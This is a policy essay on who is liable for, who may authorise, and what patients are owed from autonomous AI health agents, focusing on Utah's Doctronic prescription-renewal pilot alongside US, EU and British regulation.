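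A human operator in this position may be partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver, who had not been watching the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. However, Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and the driver had no say in that.

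In medicine, the nearest human is usually the clinician who signs the order. Xie and colleagues cite research on people working alongside AI systems, in which the humans tended to take responsibility for failures while the whole system got the credit for successes. A doctor with 80 orders to approve is in a crumple zone if her employer set the pace, the agent left out a vital fact and hers is the only signature on the order. This does not apply if she had the time, the facts and the authority to refuse but did not look.

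Experiments with mock jurors suggest that AI can make a doctor's mistake look worse. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a study in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a bleed in the brain. The share who sided with the patient rose from 56.3 per cent when no AI was involved to 72.9 per cent when an AI had flagged the bleed. Some of that increase is reasonable, since ignoring a correct warning is worse than missing a bleed unaided. When participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, support for the patient fell to 48.8 per cent.

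How the radiologist worked also mattered. In a second study, about 75 per cent of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Real jurors hear experts and deliberate, so these percentages may not hold in a trial. But a doctor who knows of these results has a reason to go along with an agent even when she thinks it is wrong, because disagreeing could be held against her in court.

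### How American law would treat an agent

In the United States, a patient harmed by an agent could sue under several legal doctrines, most of them state law. Courts developed these doctrines for people and ordinary products, and none fits an agent exactly.

Malpractice law applies to clinicians. If a doctor approved the agent's decision, a court would ask how carefully a reasonably competent doctor would have checked it. No one has settled that standard yet. If most doctors come to approve renewals in ten seconds, defence lawyers will cite that custom as evidence of the standard, although courts can find that a whole profession has been careless. If no clinician saw the decision, the patient may have no obvious person to sue.

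**Employer liability** makes an employer pay for harm that employees carelessly cause in the course of their work. An agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be an employee or be careless in the legal sense. A court could extend the doctrine by analogy, reasoning that the hospital gave the agent a nurse's work and controlled how the agent did it. Otherwise, the doctrine covers only carelessness by the staff who set up, used or supervised the agent.

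**Hospital negligence** concerns the hospital's own conduct. American courts have recognised since the 1960s that a hospital must take reasonable care in choosing its staff, maintaining its equipment and supervising treatment. This doctrine suits many failures of oversight. A patient's lawyer could ask whether the hospital tested the agent on its own patients, tracked its errors and gave reviewers enough time. But few hospitals have established practices for agents, so there is little to compare a hospital's conduct with.

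**Product liability** applies to the maker of a defective product. In principle the patient does not have to prove carelessness, but many states require evidence that a safer design was feasible if the defect is in the design. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Makers of prescription drugs and devices can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is expected to pass the warning on. If an agent treats patients without a doctor, its maker might have to warn the patients directly.

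The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the FDA's strictest form of device approval protects manufacturers from most claims under state law. The Associated Press reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in the Utah pilot of Doctronic's renewal service, but a decision not to intervene is much weaker than an approval.

### What courts have decided

No court appears to have ruled on who is liable when a health agent acting on its own injures a patient. Decisions about other software give some indication of how a court might rule.

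The closest legal case to one about harm caused by an autonomous health agent is *Lowe v. Cerner*, in which a patient suffered brain damage after surgery. Her doctor had ordered continuous monitoring of her oxygen level, but the hospital's ordering software allegedly scheduled it for the next day by default. In 2022 a federal appeals court revived the claim against the software's maker. The case suggests that a software company can face a claim even when a doctor entered the order.

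In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's claims to proceed against the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot her son had used before his suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case. Other families have sued over consumer chatbots, including a couple who filed against OpenAI in August 2025 after their son's suicide. These cases concern conversations about self-harm rather than an agent's decisions about treatment.

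A company is unlikely to escape liability by blaming its agent. Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a customer about fares, and the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. The sum was small and the ruling does not bind American courts, but a court would be very unlikely to accept the same defence from a hospital.

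### The European Union's new rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon give patients a clearer claim against an agent's maker. It covers products that enter the market or service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but the technology's complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. A company cannot use its terms of service to exclude or limit this liability.

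The directive covers defective products, not careless treatment, so courts still decide under national law whether a doctor or hospital was negligent. The European Commission proposed separate rules on fault in cases involving AI but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Discipline and damages in Utah's pilot

Under Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, anyone harmed by the system keeps every legal remedy against the company, including the right to sue. Doctronic must also protect the office and the state's licensing division from any claims that arise from its work.

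The state gave up some of its power to discipline doctors. Its licensing division agreed not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal. The protection applies only if the doctor relied on the system and did not deal directly with the patient or another health professional, even though doctors can normally be disciplined for prescribing to people they have never assessed. A doctor who phoned to check on a patient would apparently lose the protection, but would also be less likely to need it.

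There is a reasonable case for this promise. Disciplining a doctor for a decision she never saw would make her a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure she had little control over, and few doctors would join the pilot on those terms. But the division did not transfer the duty to another licensed professional. Once doctors stop reviewing every renewal, there may be no professional who has to explain a bad one to a licensing body.

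The company's own terms were at first much less generous to patients. Doctronic (2024) told users that its service was "frequently incorrect" and did not practise medicine. That was fair warning for a chatbot meant to help people talk to their doctors, but the company later began renewing prescriptions. In its memorandum of May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to a clause saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The same part of the terms denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would have needed more than 50 renewals in six months for the fees to exceed $200.

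The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause altogether and removing both the denial of a relationship and the cap for renewals. American courts often refuse to enforce clauses that excuse negligent medical care, so the old terms might have failed in court. They could still have done harm, because an injured patient who read them might never have called a lawyer.

By late June, Doctronic had redrafted its *Terms of Service* to remove the malpractice denial and exempt Utah renewals from the $200 cap. The version in place in late November keeps both changes. For renewals, the company now limits its liability to whatever its insurance, or that of its affiliated medical group, will cover. The terms do not state the amount, so a patient cannot tell whether it would pay for lifelong care after a stroke.

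Under the current terms, disputes go to private arbitration, without a jury, unless the patient opts out by letter within 30 days of registering or agreeing to the terms. Arbitration decisions are usually confidential and set no precedent, so even a series of claims might leave the law as unclear as it is now. The terms also count each renewal as the named doctor's practice of medicine, "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal".

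The doctor's position is odd because a patient can sue her for malpractice over a renewal she never saw, even though the state has promised not to discipline her for it. The arrangement is good for the patient, who gains an identifiable defendant with insurance. Its fairness to the doctor depends on whether she agreed to it freely and can change or stop the system.

### A bleed after a renewal

Suppose the pilot has reached the phase where doctors check only a sample of renewals. An 81-year-old man takes 5 milligrams of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day for an irregular heartbeat. Under the drug's US label, a patient his age should take half that dose if his creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, is 1.5 milligrams per decilitre or higher. Three weeks ago, a hospital measured his at 1.9. The result is in the hospital's electronic health record, but nobody has told him.

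The agent checks the pharmacy records, which contain no test results, and asks the patient whether his health has changed. He truthfully answers that it hasn't, as far as he knows. The agent renews the full dose for 90 days, and five weeks later he is in hospital with a serious stomach bleed.

| | Causing the harm | Deserving blame | Owing compensation | Answering to a professional body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
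| **Patient** | Took the tablets as directed | None, if he answered honestly | Owes nothing | Not applicable |
| **Agent's maker** | Its system authorised the wrong dose | Substantial, because it knew that kidney results were missing | The most likely to pay, for negligence or a defective product | Has no medical licence to lose, but the state can end the agreement |
| **Named doctor** | Lent her authority to the prescription | Little for this renewal, more if she approved a protocol without a kidney test | Possibly, for malpractice | The licensing division has agreed not to act |
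| **Pharmacist** | Dispensed the drug | Little, unless something on the prescription looked wrong | Possibly, but the claim would be weak | Yes, with no exemption under the agreement |
| **State** | Allowed the service to operate | Some, for leaving a known weakness in place | Probably nothing, because Utah law shields licensing decisions | None, though officials answer to legislators and voters |

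There is no responsibility gap here. Nobody could have predicted this man's bleed, but the danger was well known. In May, the state's AI office proposed a stricter rule for blood thinners that required current blood tests on file. That rule would probably have stopped the renewal, but the office left it out of the contract changes it later published. After May, neither the company nor the state could reasonably call the problem unforeseeable.

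The pharmacist is the most exposed relative to her influence. The state's promise covers only clinicians whom Doctronic employs or contracts, so a pharmacist at an independent pharmacy remains fully answerable to her regulator. She could see that an AI had issued the prescription and could have referred it to a doctor, but she would have had little reason to, because it repeated the man's usual dose. She would be the easiest person in the pilot to discipline if officials wanted to discipline someone.

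The person most at fault may be outside the pilot. Someone at the hospital ordered the kidney test, and someone should have read the result and told the man to change his dose. Utah law normally makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. Doctronic's lawyers would therefore argue that the hospital was mostly at fault, and the man might have to claim against both to recover his full losses.

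He would also have to show that the wrong dose caused the bleed, since blood thinners can cause bleeding at the right dose too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 4 in 100 patients like him bleed in a year on the correct dose and 6 in 100 on the full dose. The excess dose then accounts for 2 of the 6 bleeds, so the chance that it caused his is one in three. Civil courts generally require a probability above one half, so on these figures alone he could lose even though the renewal was plainly wrong. The calculation would favour him only if the wrong dose more than doubled the risk. Other evidence, such as an unusually high level of the drug in his blood, could help him.

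A human doctor's patient would also struggle to prove causation. But a company that makes the same error thousands of times could harm many people, each of whom would probably lose a lawsuit brought alone. In the example, 10,000 such patients would suffer about 200 extra bleeds a year, and no patient could show that their own bleed was one of the 200. Doctronic's patients also cannot combine their claims because its terms rule out class actions. The state's power to change or end the pilot is a better remedy for this kind of harm than lawsuits.

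### Proposals to make someone answerable

In May, the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) backed the Utah medical board's call to suspend the pilot. On 30 July, Public Citizen (2026) and ten other organisations sent a second letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards, the national body for the boards that license doctors. They asked it to press state boards to oppose AI prescription renewals pending a review of their legality, safety and accountability.

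The letter sets out five principles. A licensed clinician who has meaningfully reviewed the patient's circumstances should be accountable for every prescription, diagnosis and treatment recommendation. Boards should require evidence that clinicians sometimes override or reject an AI's output. Patients should know when AI is involved and how far a doctor has reviewed its work. Companies should keep records of what the system relied on, what it recommended and how the clinician responded. Boards should work with federal regulators where the software may be a medical device.

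The demand for records is the most persuasive, because the man with the bleed would need to know what the agent asked him and which records it checked. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic promised to log every decision, but the agreement exempts its system from the ordinary telehealth duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. He could probably obtain the log during a legal dispute, but he might need it before then to decide whether to bring a claim.

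The groups also complained that some AI vendors keep broad contractual protections. The complaint fitted Doctronic's old terms well but fits the redrafted ones less closely. The groups' first principle would be expensive because a doctor would have to review every renewal, including those for hay fever tablets. It could also create new crumple zones if employers responded by giving doctors hundreds of renewals to approve. Tracking how often doctors reject renewals would help to show whether this was happening, although a low rate could also mean that the agent was working well.

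Utah's AI office has since proposed a different solution in draft legislation for the state's 2027 session, which it published on 24 November and Nonalgorithmic summarises. Under the draft, no agreement with the state could waive malpractice liability. If an agent acts before a clinician has reviewed its decision, anyone who controls the agent would count as a health care provider and could face a malpractice claim. That includes the developer and anyone else with the practical ability to configure or disable it. The patient could recover the full amount from any one of them, so the 81-year-old could collect from Doctronic, which would then have to settle the others' shares with them.

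The draft also gives clinicians some protection from taking the blame for an AI tool's errors. The law would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong output had met the standard of care, unless a reasonable clinician would have caught the error. Hospitals and developers would get no such presumption. A hospital would have to state in writing, for each AI tool, who must review its output, who is told about its failures and who answers legal claims. Review would not count as meaningful under the draft if the hospital assigned a clinician too many cases to judge properly.

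The draft is less clear about a doctor who is only the named prescriber. She might not benefit from the presumption, because she never saw the output and so did not act on it. If she has the authority to stop the agent, she might count as one of the people who control it, and a patient could then recover the full amount from her. The office has asked for comments on the draft, and legislators could settle this point before they vote.

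## Who may authorise an agent to practise

Utah's draft law would make it clearer who pays when an agent injures a patient. In the United States, the states and the FDA share the earlier decision about whether the agent may treat patients at all. States decide who may practise medicine, and the FDA decides which medical devices companies may sell.

### Why neither authority is enough

Suppose a company wants its agent to change the dose of the dizzy woman's blood pressure tablets. The FDA could review the software as a device, but clearing it would not make it a prescriber. Under federal drug law, a prescription must come from a practitioner licensed to give that drug, and states decide who those practitioners are. State medical boards examine and discipline people, so a board has nobody to discipline if an agent works without a doctor. Their national federation, FSMB (2024), accepted that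 boards have limited power to regulate AI directly, though only they have explicit authority over the doctors who use it.

A company can therefore have a state's permission without having federal permission. For example, Utah's promise not to enforce its licensing rules against Doctronic does not exempt the company from federal device law.

H.R. 238, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 by David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, would connect the two systems. It would allow AI to count as a prescriber of a drug if a state statute authorised it to prescribe that drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it as a device. The bill does not specify what evidence an agent needs, who should supervise it or who pays for its mistakes. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

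### Three models compared

Device authorisation is the established route. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, though most do not generate text or images, according to MedTech Dive, a trade news site.

The most detailed academic proposal for licensing agents comes from Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, who published it in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman gave the example of an agent for a rural health centre that has lost most of its doctors. The agent would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, and pass any relevant specialist exams. It would then work in the clinic under supervision, with clinicians reviewing a set number of its cases. After that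 it would receive a licence for certain tasks in that clinic, such as taking histories and recommending next steps, but it could not prescribe without a clinician.

The third model is a sandbox such as Utah's. The table compares it with the other two.

| | Device authorisation | Licence proposed by Bergman and colleagues | Sandbox in Utah's Doctronic pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests the agent?** | The maker, and FDA staff review the results | Examiners, then clinicians where the agent will work | The company's own doctors, who report to the state |
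| **On what?** | The finished product, for the use its maker states | Exam questions, then real patients under supervision | Real requests from patients, from the first day |
| **What limits its scope?** | The authorised use | A list of tasks in one setting | A contract with a list of drugs and three phases |
| **Who can withdraw permission?** | The FDA | Presumably a new federal office, which could also refuse renewal | The state, and the agreement lapses after 12 months |
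| **What happens after an update?** | A significant change needs a new review, unless the FDA agreed a plan for it in advance | Monitoring continues, and the licence comes up for renewal every year or two | The company may update the system without restarting the count of reviewed cases |

Of the three approaches, a sandbox lets an agent reach patients with the least evidence, which is acceptable only if doctors catch its errors at the start. But it can also produce the evidence needed for the other two. Updates are a problem in all three, because the company that sells an agent often rents the underlying language model from another company, which can change it.

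### The FDA's plan to test competence

The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 borrows from the licensing model without proposing a licence. The agency usually tests software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), it thinks a generative system may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical. Examiners likewise cannot test doctors on every patient they might meet, so they test general abilities instead.

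The first stage would be benchmarking, which means running the finished product, and not just the language model inside it, through large numbers of test cases. According to Innolitics, the paper lists ten things to test, in four groups:

- **Safety.** The product should recognise emergencies, stay within its permitted role when users try to manipulate it, and defer to a clinician when it is uncertain.
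- **Clinical proficiency.** It should know current guidelines, ask the right follow-up questions, calculate doses correctly and explain itself clearly.
- **Generalisability.** Its answers should stay reliable when someone repeats or rewords a question, and for patients with different accents, dialects or levels of literacy.
- **Agentic competence.** It should plan within safe limits, notice when a tool has failed, and stop for a human before doing anything irreversible.

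This is much closer to a health assessment standard than an exam is. An agent that never asks about black stools could pass a knowledge test but should fail when graded on its follow-up questions. The FDA would accept a language model as the grader if it were independent of both the product's maker and the model's developer, although such graders have been poor at noticing omissions.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, would check whether these abilities carry over to real care. The paper describes five methods, in rising order of rigour and of risk to patients. A maker could run the product on old patient records, or on current cases with its output hidden from everyone treating the patient (shadow deployment). The maker could also have actors play patients, as in the AMIE studies, or ask clinicians to judge the product's work on real cases. The most demanding is a prospective study,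 which follows patients after the product is used in their care, though the FDA might not require one for every product.

Shadow deployment is attractive because nobody sees the agent's answers, so they cannot harm anyone. However, it suits programs that read records better than agents that interview patients, because a hidden agent cannot ask its own questions and has to rely on the clinician's. The maker of an interviewing agent would also need to test it with actors or in supervised conversations.

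For open-ended answers, the agency suggests comparing an agent with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. About half of clinicians do better than the median, so an agent that only just met the median standard would be worse than the doctor many patients already have, though clearly better than having no doctor.

### More monitoring in exchange for less testing

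The paper's most important idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if its maker monitors it closely afterwards. Makers could repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watch for gradual changes in performance. The agency also asks whether supervisory AI agents could do some of this work.

A good argument for this trade is that a study before launch examines one version of an agent on one group of patients, and a study of 500 patients will probably miss a fault that affects one in 5,000. But monitoring can find a fault only after it has occurred in practice. If clinicians review a random 2 per cent of cases and recognise every serious error they see, an average of 50 serious errors will occur by the time they see the first. The average is the same however rare the errors are, though rarer errors take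 longer to find. Complaints and injury reports may reveal a fault sooner, but the trade is still much easier to justify for an acne cream than for a blood thinner.

Lenz notes that the FDA has previously offered to let later data fill gaps in early evidence but, in her experience, has been reluctant to do so. She also thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers, while the proposals for testing before sale appear to fit existing processes.

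The paper does not settle how much evidence each level of risk would require, how many patients a study needs, or whether current law permits the whole approach. The FDA proposes no separate rules for agentic systems but asks whether they need extra checks. It also asks how a maker should detect a change to a language model that another company runs. One suggestion is a confidential file in which the developer would tell the FDA about the model's training data, known failures in health care and plans for updates. Filing would be voluntary, and the agency acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

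Comments closed on 19 October. Covington says formal policy could still be months or years away, noting that the FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its key guidance only years later.

### TEMPO and products without authorisation

Some products can already reach patients before the FDA has authorised them. Under a pilot called TEMPO, the agency does not enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, for selected digital health devices. The products must serve patients in ACCESS, a Medicare payment model for chronic disease that began in July 2026 and pays for measurable improvements in health. The FDA may also decline to enforce its research rules on informed consent and ethics committees, according to the National Law Review.

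In return, makers must collect and report data on patient outcomes. The FDA plans to admit up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas. It weighs the risk to patients, whether there is a reasonable expectation of benefit, and the maker's plan for collecting data.

On 22 July the FDA announced the first participant, and the only one at that point, as Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) describes a programme that gives patients tailored guidance and "AI insights" and helps to screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes. The description does not include prescribing or changing a drug, and the FDA had not yet evaluated whether the programme works for these uses. TEMPO has therefore not so far given patients access to an autonomous prescriber, but it allows the FDA to do so without first settling the questions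 in its discussion paper.

People often join a diabetes programme when their blood sugar is unusually high, and many would improve somewhat without it. Unless someone compares participants with similar patients outside the programme, a maker could report a real improvement that its product did not cause.

### What a licence would be a licence for

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wants states to license AI companies as health care providers. One reason given in its model bill, the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), is that an agent's work cannot be reimbursed without a licence, so companies either charge patients cash, which excludes those who cannot pay, or sell to existing providers. The institute also argues that licensing would ensure AI companies carry malpractice insurance.

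Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) examines the September version, under which a company could receive a provisional licence for two years, and a full one once its AI performed at least as well as a "reasonably prudent" human provider. If the state did not decide an application within 90 days, the company would get its provisional licence automatically by swearing that it qualified. The state could not materially restrict what AI providers do unless two-thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor agreed. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa this year.

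The payment argument is reasonable, because an agent that only paying customers can use will not help the patients with the least access to care. But the 90-day rule would undo much of the purpose of licensing, because it would approve an agent by default when the regulator missed the deadline. Medical boards do not license graduates that way. States with few technical staff would be the most likely to miss the deadline and the least able to catch a bad product later.

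The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, opposes giving AI a doctor's licence, answering "Not AI" in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* In June it adopted a policy that AI used for diagnosis, prescribing or managing care must work within a physician-led team, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. Some members wanted to go further, and a resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

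In October the AMA published a framework for agents that take on clinical functions. Its central principle is that an agent must earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through good performance. Vaidya (2026) explains in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* that agents worry the association's members because software that completes several steps without a person can do serious harm before a clinician can intervene. The framework uses the word "licensure", but a footnote, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, defines it as permission "to operate in a defined clinical capacity, not licensure to practice medicine".

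The AMA's position is therefore closer to Bergman's than the argument over the word suggests. Both would authorise an agent for particular functions, based on evidence, and would keep checking it. They differ mainly over doctors' involvement. Bergman argues that helping existing clinicians to work faster cannot make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors, and that only agents working with little or no supervision can. The AMA represents people whose work such agents would replace, so its argument should be examined carefully but not dismissed. Cicero's bill would protect AI companies at least as effectively as the AMA's position would protect doctors, partly by capping some damages for companies in a sandbox.

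In *Healthcare workers warn*, published by AFT, a union that represents health workers, nurses and doctors argue that licensed AI would weaken the human relationships on which good care depends, as well as raising safety concerns. Examining the agent cannot answer the objection about relationships, since an agent could pass every test and still fail to comfort a frightened patient.

In 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards set up a working group to identify the risks of agents that practise medicine with little or no supervision, and to recommend what boards should require. On 8 December the federation called for tighter oversight and accountability for AI that delivers medical services such as diagnosis or prescription renewals (Landi, 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*). The federation cannot impose its recommendations,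 so their effect depends on how many state boards adopt them.

### What the states allow

BOC's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026), slides from an August conference held by the body that certifies athletic trainers, names only Utah as running a sandbox for health AI. Texas has a general AI sandbox that health companies can apply to join. A national coalition is preparing sandbox bills for the 2027 legislative sessions. Another conservative group, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), has published its own model bill, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. It covers any system, however autonomous, that performs functions for a specific patient that would count as practising medicine if a licensed person performed them. That wording would probably cover the chatbot that told a man to stop his blood thinner.

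At least four states have passed laws restricting what care AI may provide or how it may be described. Illinois reserves therapy for licensed professionals and lets them use AI mainly for supporting tasks, as the National Law Review explains. Nevada bars companies from offering AI as a provider of mental health care. Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025) describes an Oregon law that stops chatbots from using the title "nurse". California bans any wording that implies a licensed person is giving the care (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026), and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. In August, Washington's medical commission was drafting a policy that only humans can hold licences.

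None of these four laws specifically stops an agent from renewing blood pressure tablets. But every state already forbids practising medicine without a licence, and a company that sold such a service without a waiver could face prosecution or an injunction. Counting only the four laws therefore understates how restricted agents are. The number of states that have created an exception for prescribing agents matters more, and Utah is the only clear example.

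### Europe and Britain

In the European Union, most software devices that influence treatment need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess products. The required scrutiny rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software is in the highest class, class III, if its decisions could cause death or irreversible damage. An agent that starts and stops blood thinners would very likely be in class III.

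The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of duties for devices that need this outside assessment. Makers must manage the quality of their data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, although the Act does not require a person to approve each decision. These duties were originally due to start in August 2027, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them and easing how they apply to medical devices. A year earlier, the main organisation of European doctors had asked for stricter controls, according to ICT&health's *European doctors call for tighter rules for AI in healthcare* (2024).

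European approval also covers only the product. In 2022 a Lithuanian company, Oxipit, gained approval for software that reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, but the software is fixed automation with one narrow task. Each country decides who may prescribe, and EU rules on using prescriptions across borders define a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession. As in the United States, an agent could therefore be a lawful product without being allowed to prescribe in any of the 27 member states.

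Since 2024, Britain's medicines regulator has run a sandbox called AI Airlock, in which it works with a few companies to find out what evidence their products would need. Taking part does not authorise a product for sale. The sandbox is safer than Utah's approach but produces less information about what happens when an agent acts.

### How far an agent resembles a licensed doctor

Advocates of licensing are right that the medical profession has long experience of deciding when to trust people whose decisions cannot all be checked in advance. Some parts of medical licensing suit software better than others.

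Current medical exams are a poor test for AI agents. Leading language models have outscored typical human candidates on medical exam questions for several years, so Bergman's first hurdle would exclude few serious products. An exam score also predicts less about how software will act than about how a doctor will. A doctor who can list the signs of ketoacidosis will usually act on them, whereas ChatGPT Health named the condition and then told the patient that the problem could wait. A better exam would be a conversation in which the patient leaves out the most important fact.

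Supervised practice transfers better to agents, but it has a different purpose. A junior doctor learns from being corrected, but an agent usually does not unless its maker retrains it or changes its instructions, and then the clinic has a different agent from the one the supervisors checked. Supervising an agent is mainly a way to measure how often it fails, so it requires a fixed version, enough cases and reviewers who can find out what the agent missed.

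Limits on scope may work better for software than for people. A medical licence is broad and relies mostly on doctors' judgement not to attempt things they do badly, whereas a hospital can withhold an agent's permission to order certain drugs. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose granting authority for each combination of task and action in a particular workflow, not for a product as a whole. An "automation scope of practice" would record what the agent may do and under what conditions, and a separate safety case would set out the evidence for each permission and the remaining risks. An agent might order a kidney test without a signature but need one to change a dose. It might also lose its permission to renew blood thinners whenever its connection to the laboratory fails. Liu and Liu's examples illustrate how to classify an agent's actions but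 do not show that any of those actions is safe.

The threat of losing a career makes a doctor careful, but personal sanctions hardly apply to an agent, because only the company behind it can respond to a threat. Revoking an agent's permission could also disrupt care for many more patients. When a board suspends a doctor, perhaps 2,000 patients have to find another one. If it suspended an agent that renewed prescriptions for 200,000 people, all of them would need a clinician at once, which might make officials hesitate to act. A state could reduce the problem by requiring every company to show, before its agent starts work, who would take over the patients if the agent were suspended.

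A licence also gives a doctor some independence from her employer. If a clinic tells her to approve renewals without looking at them, she can refuse, and the risk to her licence gives her a good reason to do so. An agent follows whatever settings the company chooses. A licensing law could restore part of this protection by requiring a named doctor who can switch the agent off and who would be disciplined if she ignored clear signs of danger. Cicero's bill requires each company to name a physician as medical director, but under it the role carries no automatic professional liability for what the AI does.

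## What patients are owed: disclosure, consent and fair access

A state can permit an agent to treat patients, but each patient still has to agree to the treatment. Informed consent to a medical act requires that the patient is capable of deciding, understands the act and the facts that bear on the decision, and is free to refuse. Courts in some US states judge disclosure by what a reasonable patient would want to know, while others judge it by what a reasonable doctor would disclose.

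Doctors usually ask for a signature only before surgery or another risky procedure. A patient who wants a repeat prescription consents by requesting it and taking the tablets. This is usually enough because she knows roughly what a doctor does, whereas few patients know what an agent does.

### What she should know before the agent acts

Suppose the dizzy 72-year-old woman asks an agent to renew her blood pressure tablets. Five facts would matter to her:

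- **It is software.** Otherwise she may expect it to notice things that a person would, such as how unsteady she sounds.
- **Whether a clinician reviews her case.** She should also know whether this happens before or after the pharmacy receives the prescription.
- **What the agent cannot see.** If it has no blood pressure readings or kidney results, she may be the only person who can supply them.
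- **How the company uses her data.** This includes who else receives the data.
- **How to reach a person.** She needs to know how long it takes and what it costs.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, asked for much the same in a letter to Utah's medical board in June. It wants patients to understand when AI is in use, what part it plays in decisions, how doctors oversee it and what its limits are.

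Patients have some idea of what a hurried doctor might miss, but almost none of what a piece of software might miss. That is a reason to tell them about the software's limits, even though doctors don't usually disclose their own. A doctor who approves prescription renewals for an absent colleague, for example, rarely tells the patient that she skipped the test results.

### Testing Utah's notice

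The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says state law requires every sandbox agreement to specify what a company must disclose to consumers. The office's agreement with Doctronic lists the facts a patient must see before the system discusses her renewal. The table compares these facts with the five above.

| What she needs to know | What the required notice contains | What it leaves out |
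|---|---|---|
| It is software | A statement that she is interacting with generative AI | Nothing |
| Whether a clinician reviews her case | Nothing | Whether a doctor checks her renewal, and when |
| What the agent cannot see | Nothing | That it may lack her test results and hospital letters |
| How the company uses her data | The "precise manner, means, and extent" of use and sharing | Little, if she reads it |
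| How to reach a person | The company's contact details and a way to complain to the state | How to get a doctor's review, though Doctronic promises to show this option throughout the process |

The notice therefore omits the two facts that most directly affect the patient's safety. She must acknowledge it before she can continue, but her click shows only that the notice appeared on her screen.

A patient who looks for the missing facts elsewhere may find wrong ones. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026), a web page updated on 23 July, tells patients that "a human physician does not need to approve each individual renewal". Doctors were still approving every renewal at that time. The error did no obvious harm, because patients had more protection than the page described. But review will decrease if the pilot moves to its later phases, and the required disclosures do not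 include telling patients when that happens.

Clinicians often check understanding by asking patients to explain a plan in their own words. An agent could do this too, by asking the woman whether a doctor will see her renewal before the pharmacy does and correcting her if she is wrong. It could also tell patients what information it can't see when that information matters. A patient is more likely to remember last month's kidney test if the agent says it can't see her results and then immediately asks about them.

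Health services have struggled to explain much simpler software. The Hastings Center describes research suggesting that patients may not be told enough about programs that record and transcribe their appointments, including where the data go.

### When a consumer service reads the full record

HIPAA, the main US medical privacy law, covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and companies that handle records on their behalf. It generally does not cover a consumer service that a patient chooses for herself. If she connects her hospital record to a chatbot, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but usually not the chatbot company's. The company's privacy policy largely determines what happens to her data, within the limits of consumer protection law and some state laws. In 2023 GoodRx, a drug discount service, agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle federal charges that it had shared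 users' health information with companies such as Facebook and Google.

Doctronic calls itself "HIPAA-aligned", which is not a legal status. But under its agreement with Utah for the state's pilot, the company may not sell patients' data or use them for advertising or other commercial purposes, even after removing names. The company also promises never to train AI models on patients' information, yet its proposal to the state describes "feedback loops" that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training. Both statements could be true if the company uses only overall results, but patients have no way to check. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, a legal commentary, recommends clear documentation and oversight to confirm that the company keeps its promise.

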